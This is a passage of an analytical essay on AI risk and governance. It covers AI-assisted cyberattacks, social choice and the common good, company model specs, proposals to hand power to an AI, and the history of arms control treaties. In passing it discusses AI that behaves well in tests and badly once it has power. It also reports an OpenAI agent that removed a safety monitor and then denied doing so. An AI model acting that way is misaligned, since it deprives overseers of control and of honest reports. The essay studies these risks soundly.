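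Other countries had similar trouble. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the spring's daily rate, though it is unclear how many involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

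The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This is substantial evidence for the adaptation view, because the defences already exist and AI is helping to improve them. Horne said developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

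But many organisations don't use the defences they have. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Even good defences may have to improve as attacks multiply. An organisation that stops 99% of 100 attempts a year lets one through. With eight times as many attempts, it lets eight through unless it stops a larger share. The real effect may be smaller, because repairing a flaw defeats every attack that depends on it.

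Defenders also can't use AI the way attackers do, as the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* points out. An intruder loses little if his AI crashes the computer it is attacking, but a hospital can't let a defensive AI experiment freely on the machines that keep patients alive.

The reassurance about familiar weaknesses may not last either. On 1 December the NCSC announced a step change in AI's hacking ability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking. If that gap holds, criminals may be able to run models this capable on their own computers by mid-2027.

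Kapoor and Narayanan say preparation is lacking because resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to act. A president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. They still think governments should take on the harder task of building resilience, because restrictions would at best delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months. But a few months would help a hospital that was repairing its systems, so a short delay and a programme of repairs could work well together.

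### Accidents that happen only once

Road safety improved because no single crash could kill more than a tiny fraction of the population, and the survivors could change the rules. Learning from accidents does not work if the first serious one is irreversible, as it would be with the civilisation-destroying inventions that Bostrom fears.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI would normally have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone gave it power over something vital. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before letting it run a factory. This argument works well for an AI that misunderstands instructions, but not for one that behaves well during tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining the inside of a model, using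 other AI systems to watch it, and relying on several layers of defence in case one fails.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that calling a risk speculative justifies giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports that objection. Astronomers had years to take more measurements before any impact, and if the danger had remained, governments would have had good reason to prepare a mission to deflect the asteroid. Nobody knows whether AI research will give a clear answer before someone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe.

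The reply is more persuasive in arguing that resilience makes society more likely to recover from any accident. Offline copies of data, spare generators and stocks of medicine would help against a hostile state, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that one company could become so large that its failure would cause civilisation to collapse, so they want to spread control of AI more widely. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to contain, if one is possible.

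Deliberate harm by governments is another problem for this view, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Liability and insurance can push a carmaker to make safer cars because courts can hold it liable. The people of the Congo had no court that could make King Leopold compensate them, and he had no insurer that could charge him more for causing harm.

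## Whether good values in the machine would be enough

King Leopold would have had little power in the Congo if his soldiers had refused his orders. An AI with good values might refuse such orders reliably. If developers gave every AI human values and some idea of the common good, perhaps people would no longer have to restrain themselves. But developers would first need an account of the common good that an AI could follow, and everyone who controls an AI would have to accept that account.

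### Accounts of the common good

In ordinary politics, the common good means what members of a community provide for everyone because they owe it to one another to look after certain shared interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* gives courts, parks, clean air and national defence as standard examples. The common good differs from total welfare, which utilitarians use to judge actions. They count the total pleasure minus the total pain an action produces, and what people owe one another as fellow citizens matters only if it changes that result.

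These ideas can lead to different decisions. In 1957 Parliament allowed the city of Liverpool to dam a valley in north Wales for its water supply, although 35 of the 36 Welsh MPs opposed the plan. The reservoir flooded the village of Capel Celyn, and 48 people lost their homes. A utilitarian would weigh their loss against the benefit to hundreds of thousands of people in Liverpool, and would probably approve the dam.

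*Common Good, The*, an encyclopedia article, outlines three other approaches. On a rights-based account, everyone should enjoy certain opportunities and resources equally, and no benefit to Liverpool could justify violating the villagers' rights. On a deliberative account, people discover the common good by discussing it on fair terms. Liverpool did badly by that test because going to Parliament let it avoid asking Welsh councils for planning permission. A communitarian would protect the community's way of life, and Capel Celyn was one of the few remaining places where people lived almost entirely in Welsh.

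Philosophers also disagree about whether citizens may ask what an arrangement does for them in particular. On a communal view, citizens should think only about the interests they all share. On a distributive view, a group that does badly may object on its own behalf. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities in wealth and power are acceptable only if they benefit the people who have least.

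An AI could have explained all these theories to Parliament. But it couldn't have recommended a decision without favouring some of them, and the people who trained it would have influenced which ones it favoured.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that because people's moral beliefs vary so widely, theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people can all endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true moral principles.

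Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI might follow. Suppose a man who is trying to drink less gives his AI the instruction to order a case of whisky. His intention may be to serve it at his daughter's wedding, in which case it has to arrive in time. His revealed preferences are what his past choices suggest, so if he has often bought two cases, the AI might order two. His ideal preferences are what he would want if he were well informed and had thought it over. His interests include his health. Values also cover what is right for other people, such as those on the road if he drives home after drinking. Gabriel favours principles that combine all six.

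In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people who disagree can accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Christian may support freedom of religion because she thinks forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist may support it because he wants the state to leave him alone. Rawls contrasted this with a truce between enemies, which lasts only until one of them is strong enough to win.

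Gabriel thinks human rights might provide a global overlapping consensus. He also considers asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and combining people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) adds that the principles will be legitimate only if people have a recognised right to speak about them. Open discussion should also produce better principles, because no one person or group knows the whole truth.

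An overlapping consensus would help more with honest disagreement than with deliberate harm. Rawls expected it only among reasonable citizens, meaning people willing to live with others on fair terms. A government that plans to persecute a minority isn't looking for fair terms. The consensus would give other people grounds to condemn that government, but it wouldn't change what the government's machines do.

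### When votes go round in a circle

Voting has its own difficulty, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose 100 people must decide what an AI should do when a user's messages suggest he is planning a violent crime. The AI will refuse to help him whatever the voters decide. Beyond that, it could report him to the police, warn him about the consequences, or do nothing. The voters fall into three groups.

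| Group | Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40 | Report | Warn | Do nothing |
| Second chances | 35 | Warn | Do nothing | Report |
| Privacy | 25 | Do nothing | Report | Warn |

The privacy group would prefer the AI to ignore what it reads. If it must act, they would rather involve the police, who have to follow legal procedures, than have a company's software lecture people.

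Reporting beats warning by 65 votes to 35, and warning beats doing nothing by 75 to 25, but doing nothing beats reporting by 60 to 40. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's are consistent. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the voters first decide between reporting and warning, reporting wins and then loses to doing nothing. If they first decide between warning and doing nothing, warning wins and then loses to reporting.

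A points system would avoid the circle. If each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, warning wins with 110 points, ahead of reporting with 105 and doing nothing with 85. But if a court then forbids doing nothing, reporting beats warning by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two options. Another sensible method is to disregard the narrowest majority in the circle, the 60 to 40 vote for doing nothing over reporting. That puts reporting first, so the two methods pick different winners from the same votes.

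The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method avoids every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, no way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

1. Work whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. Always produce a consistent ranking, with no circles.
3. Rank one option above another whenever everyone does.
4. Rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two.
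5. Prevent any one person's preferences from always deciding the result.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that democracy is impossible or that there is no common good. Many sets of preferences produce no circle. If people can place the options on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. The theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. If the safety group felt strongly and the others hardly cared, that might reasonably settle the question, but someone would have to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

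A more intelligent AI couldn't get around the theorem, any more than it could find the largest prime number. Its designers would have to decide which condition to give up, and in close cases that decision would determine who got their way.

### Asking the public

Researchers can measure how much people disagree in practice. Awad and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind as an online game and reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Players in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. Overall, they preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group of mostly Latin American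 countries.

The players chose to take part and were disproportionately young men, so they don't represent the population of any country. And a popular rule may still be unfair. Most of the players wanted self-driving cars to choose victims by age, but a German government commission had decided in 2017 that the cars must not do so.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research in the field, accepts that universally consistent human values may not exist, though some values appear in many cultures. Agreement is easiest to find on general principles. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that ethical guidelines for AI tend to converge on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Two governments could endorse all five, yet one could use AI to read its citizens' messages to prevent harm while the other banned this to protect privacy.

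Anthropic has trained a model on rules that the public helped to write. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a set of principles for training the model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on the staff's version and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

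The participants formed two opinion groups, and Anthropic left out statements that divided them. One such statement would have had the AI put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The project therefore reached agreement partly by leaving out how to weigh the individual against the common good.

Later consultations have also left the final decision to the companies. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge how its models should respond, and it changed some of its rules where participants disagreed with them. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reported that Microsoft had consulted focus groups while drafting its rules and was inviting comments for six weeks.

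Some people would prefer an international body to seek agreement. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by experts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, proposes a system centred on the United Nations and a global consensus on humanity's common good. Its contributors, who include Alibaba, Tencent and universities in several countries, acknowledge that countries' differing wealth and priorities have made cooperation harder.

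### The rules that companies write

For now, each company decides what values its models should have. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Microsoft released its draft code of conduct in September, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in October. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Microsoft's draft begins with a "single overriding objective", that humans keep meaningful control over AI.

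All three companies want their models to accept human oversight even when a model's own judgment differs. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Microsoft's models would never be allowed to resist correction or shutdown, and would have to treat any breach of the code as a failure. The draft also forbids them to hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). OpenAI has added similar requirements that its models should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring or shutdown (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

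Anthropic sets this priority mainly because training is imperfect, so a model may have bad values without knowing it. Claude can object openly to an instruction, but it must not lie or sabotage work to get its way.

The companies also have to decide whose instructions take priority. Under OpenAI's rules, the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Anthropic generally gives its own instructions the most weight, then those of businesses that build on Claude, then those of users, but it doesn't want Claude to blindly obey even Anthropic.

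OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a sensible worry, but OpenAI can't avoid such judgments altogether. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines on human safety and human rights that rule out uses such as genocide and mass surveillance. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left the red lines unchanged.

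Microsoft's draft prohibits help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with offensive cyber operations. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, adds that Microsoft wasn't yet training its models on these principles and planned to use a revised version from 2027. Anthropic also has absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. It wants Claude to refuse such requests even from Anthropic itself, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to help.

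If this worked, it would restore some of the protection that obedient machines would remove. But even human refusal has limits. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as an example of sacrificing a career for the common good. His deputy also refused, but the next official in line fired the prosecutor. A government whose AI refuses an order can likewise turn to another supplier or alter an open-weight model.

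Richardson's refusal still mattered, because the public heard about it and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. If an AI refused an order on a classified military network, the public might never find out.

The published rules also describe only how the companies want their models to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Companies can also exempt models from their rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-use Claude models, but not some that the company trains for specialised purposes.

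### Whether AI can help people agree

People might also use AI to discover which values they share. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from fair discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

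The participants worked in small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion privately. A language model then drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings with a voting method that favours the stronger majorities when majority preferences form a cycle. The members criticised the winning statement, and the language model revised it.

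Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements reflected dissenting criticism as well as the majority's view. But the human mediators were other participants with no special training, so a professional might have done better.

Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, worried that a small minority might have little influence on a group's statement even if the decision affected them most. She also pointed out that participants couldn't explain their feelings to one another, though doing so is one way people come to sympathise with an opponent. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts or keep discussions on topic.

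People would also have to be willing to use such a system. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch tested this in 2025 with a survey experiment on 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and they expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. Their opinions might change if they tried one.

Better discussion may help a town or a parliament, where people have to live with the result and the law will enforce it. But rival governments often already understand each other's positions well. The American and Soviet negotiators who spent years arguing over missiles knew what they had in common, but they needed ways to make sure the other side kept its promises.

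### Letting an AI decide

If people can't agree or won't keep their agreements, a well-meaning AI might decide for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested a version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where those wants converged.

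The main argument for handing power to an AI is that humans have used power badly. Rulers have started wars out of pride and starved people who were in their way. An AI without self-interest would have no such motives. If it had authority over every state, it could also end arms races by imposing the mutual coercion that Hardin thought necessary. Democracies already leave some decisions to judges and central bankers because elected politicians may be too tempted by short-term advantage.

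Suppose each of the nine governments with nuclear weapons has an independent 1% chance of starting a ruinous war in the next decade. The chance that at least one does is about 9%. If an AI could take over their decisions with only a 2% chance of an equally bad mistake, the world would be safer under the AI.

But nobody could know the figure was 2%, since an AI might pass every test and still behave badly once it had complete power. Even an AI with good motives might have a mistaken idea of what benefits people. In the late 1950s Mao Zedong's government imposed its farming methods across China, and they contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions. When many governments make their own decisions, some avoid the mistake and others can learn from them, whereas a single AI could make the same mistake everywhere at once.

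Even a ruler who made no mistakes might have no right to rule. A doctor may know which operation would help a patient, but she still needs the patient's consent. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that political expertise doesn't by itself give anyone authority over other people. John Stuart Mill further objected that even under the best despot, people with no part in governing themselves would lose the ability to do it. In a passage of its rules that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly warns that a model which privately decides what future society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

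A worldwide vote to give an AI power would answer part of this objection. But people born later couldn't vote, and their values might differ from those of the voters. If Britain had handed power to an AI in 1780 and told it to uphold the country's laws and prevailing values for ever, the AI would have protected the slave trade. Yudkowsky's proposal is meant to avoid this by having the AI follow what people would want if they were wiser, but people could never check whether the AI had predicted that correctly.

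If people kept the ability to switch the AI off, whoever controlled the switch would have the final say. A government that controlled it could shut the AI down as soon as the AI stopped one of its invasions. Without a switch, the AI could restrain every government, but nobody could correct its mistakes. Before any such system took power, the governments and companies racing to build AI would have to hold back until they had good reason to trust it.

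## What arms treaties have achieved

Governments have often tried to limit weapons they feared. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to stop any country from having atomic bombs. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect other nuclear activities. Once these controls were working, the United States would destroy its bombs. A state that broke the rules would face penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

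The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls later, and he would not give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own research and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way of knowing whether someone else was arming. Neither government would go first, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

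### The spread of the bomb

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, let the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, but committed them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs.

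Only North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in its first fifty years, and no country produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the American think tank CSIS. Some members tried to build them. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, and inspectors learned its size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea made plutonium while it was a member, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

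Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may not explain the difference, because Kennedy was warning about what might happen and may have been wrong. Comparing members with non-members doesn't show whether the treaty worked either. Suppose 90 countries have no interest in the bomb and ten want one. If the 90 join the treaty and the ten stay out, no member will build a bomb and several non-members will, even if the treaty has no effect.

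CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how researchers have tried to address this problem. Six of 13 earlier statistical studies found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried a better method. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in each year, then paired members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. In the matched sample, the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

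If the countries in each pair were truly alike, the treaty cut the pursuit of nuclear weapons by more than four-fifths. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so the paired countries may differ in whether they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle. So few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's findings.

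The treaty's effect is hard to isolate in individual cases too. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 while working towards a bomb. The following year it dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, after the United States had threatened its security guarantee. The treaty gave the Americans a rule to cite, but the threat was probably the main reason South Korea gave up the plant.

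Countries that give up nuclear weapons may regret it. By 1996 Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, partly in return for a Russian promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The missiles might not have protected Ukraine, which never had the codes to launch them, but other governments may still conclude that they should keep any nuclear weapons they have.

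### Eighty years without nuclear war

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other. It explains less well why the United States didn't use them in Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that American leaders had come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable. Even leaders who didn't share this taboo clearly felt its pressure. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed at a meeting that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

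Other explanations fit some of the same evidence. In a 1967 study for the Pentagon, physicists concluded that small nuclear weapons would be of little use against forces scattered through the Vietnamese jungle, and that the enemy could badly damage American bases if its allies supplied it with such weapons. The public may also be less attached to the taboo than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

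Neither deterrence nor a taboo protects against mistakes. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm.

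In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020), a former White House official, attributes America's survival to diplomatic and military decisions and "a good deal of luck". He also thinks treaties made a mistaken launch less likely. American missiles in Europe could have reached Moscow so quickly that Soviet commanders had to be ready to fire back almost without warning. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which gave leaders on both sides more time to think.

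### The end of New START

That agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, was one of a long series between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1972 they limited each side to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. Without such limits, if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. With both sides still vulnerable to attack, each could be secure with fewer missiles.

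Other limits were less successful. The main 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on offensive weapons restricted launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries put multiple warheads on their missiles, and their arsenals grew enormously. Later treaties limited warheads and brought large cuts. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 12,000 now, though many of these reductions might have happened without a treaty because the Cold War ended.

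The Soviet Union also cheated, building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States detected the violation but stayed in the treaty and kept negotiating, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty while they were still disputing the radar. The National Institute for Public Policy uses Soviet cheating as an argument against an AI agreement with China. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) argues instead that even an agreement one side breaks can be worth keeping for the information it provides.

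The treaties have since ended. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and in 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile. The last one, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

President Vladimir Putin had proposed that Russia and the United States respect New START's central limits for another year. President Trump declined and called for broader talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place (*Как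 американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

In November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Salib expects China to make the same objection to an AI slowdown that would keep it in second place.

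### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and was the first treaty to ban the production, possession and use of a whole category of weapon.

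The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in 1973, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

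The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, because governments have not agreed on how to inspect laboratories without exposing their secrets. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly kept making biological weapons, which is the clearest example of what can go wrong when a country promises restraint and nobody checks. It is also one of the closest parallels to AI, because much of the equipment in a biological laboratory, like AI, has both civilian and military uses.

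Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention harmed the United States less than it might have, because Nixon had given up a weapon that his generals hardly wanted. A government that stopped developing frontier AI while a rival continued in secret would be giving up far more. Still, no army is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague in the Second World War. This is probably partly because a disease is hard to control once it spreads, and disgust may also play a part.

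### Chemical weapons

Countries first tried to ban poison gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. At The Hague in 1899, Germany, France and other powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which allowed Germany's defenders to claim that it had kept to the letter of the agreement. Britain and France soon used gas too, and by the end of the First World War gas had killed around 90,000 soldiers.

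The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War but didn't use them on the battlefield, partly because its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens, killing thousands in Halabja in 1988. The Security Council condemned the use of gas in the war but imposed no sanctions on Iraq. For most of the century, then, armies held back when they could expect retaliation, but the protocol did little to protect victims who couldn't retaliate.

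The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, requires members to destroy their stocks and has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. When workers in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon in the American stockpile in July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Few arms treaties have had a comparable physical result, though it took 26 years from the treaty's entry into force in 1997, and the United States finished 16 years after its original deadline.

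Destroying declared stockpiles does not remove the chemical weapons a state hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. Foreign ships removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but Syria had kept some back. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to international investigators. Russia defended Syria and used its Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate. In 2018 a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury and later killed a local woman. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it.

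Egel and Vaynman point out that Syria's violations didn't lead other members to start using chemical weapons in large numbers. This is a fair defence of the convention, because a rule can remain effective even when some people break it, as laws against murder do. But enforcement depended on who the offender's allies were, as Baruch had feared when he insisted that no state should be able to veto a punishment.

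### Landmines

The 1997 Ottawa Convention banned anti-personnel mines, which go on killing farmers and children long after a war ends. Charities and medium-sized countries secured it without the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined. More than 160 countries joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. However, countries can leave a treaty even if they have never violated it.

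In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and by late February 2026 all five had left. All five border Russia, which had used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they couldn't safely give up a weapon that a likely invader was free to use. They followed the treaty's rules, which require six months' notice and bar a country at war from leaving until the war ends.

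The countries that withdrew from the Ottawa Convention were democracies that had little wish to use mines and had kept to the treaty for years. They left when they came to see the danger from a country outside it as greater than the harm the mines would do. An AI agreement that excluded a major developer would be open to the same pressure. The length of the notice period would also matter. The convention's six months is long enough for neighbours to react to a decision about mines, but at the recent rate of progress, AI systems could change a great deal in that time.

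### Measuring the effects of treaties

Individual cases can support almost any view of treaties, so researchers have also tried to measure effects across many treaties. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of all the research on treaties' effects. The team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine their results. Those 82 covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

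*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or the sea. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

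The studies measured everything from child labour to pollution, so the team put the results on a common scale by converting each to a z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A z-statistic above about 2 usually counts as a clear effect. Suppose one treaty is estimated to have cut a pollutant by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and another to have cut the number of wars by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points. Their z-statistics would be 4 and 1.5, so the pollution treaty would appear more successful, although the other may have done far more good. Wars and nuclear programmes are rare, so estimates of what prevents them will nearly always be uncertain.

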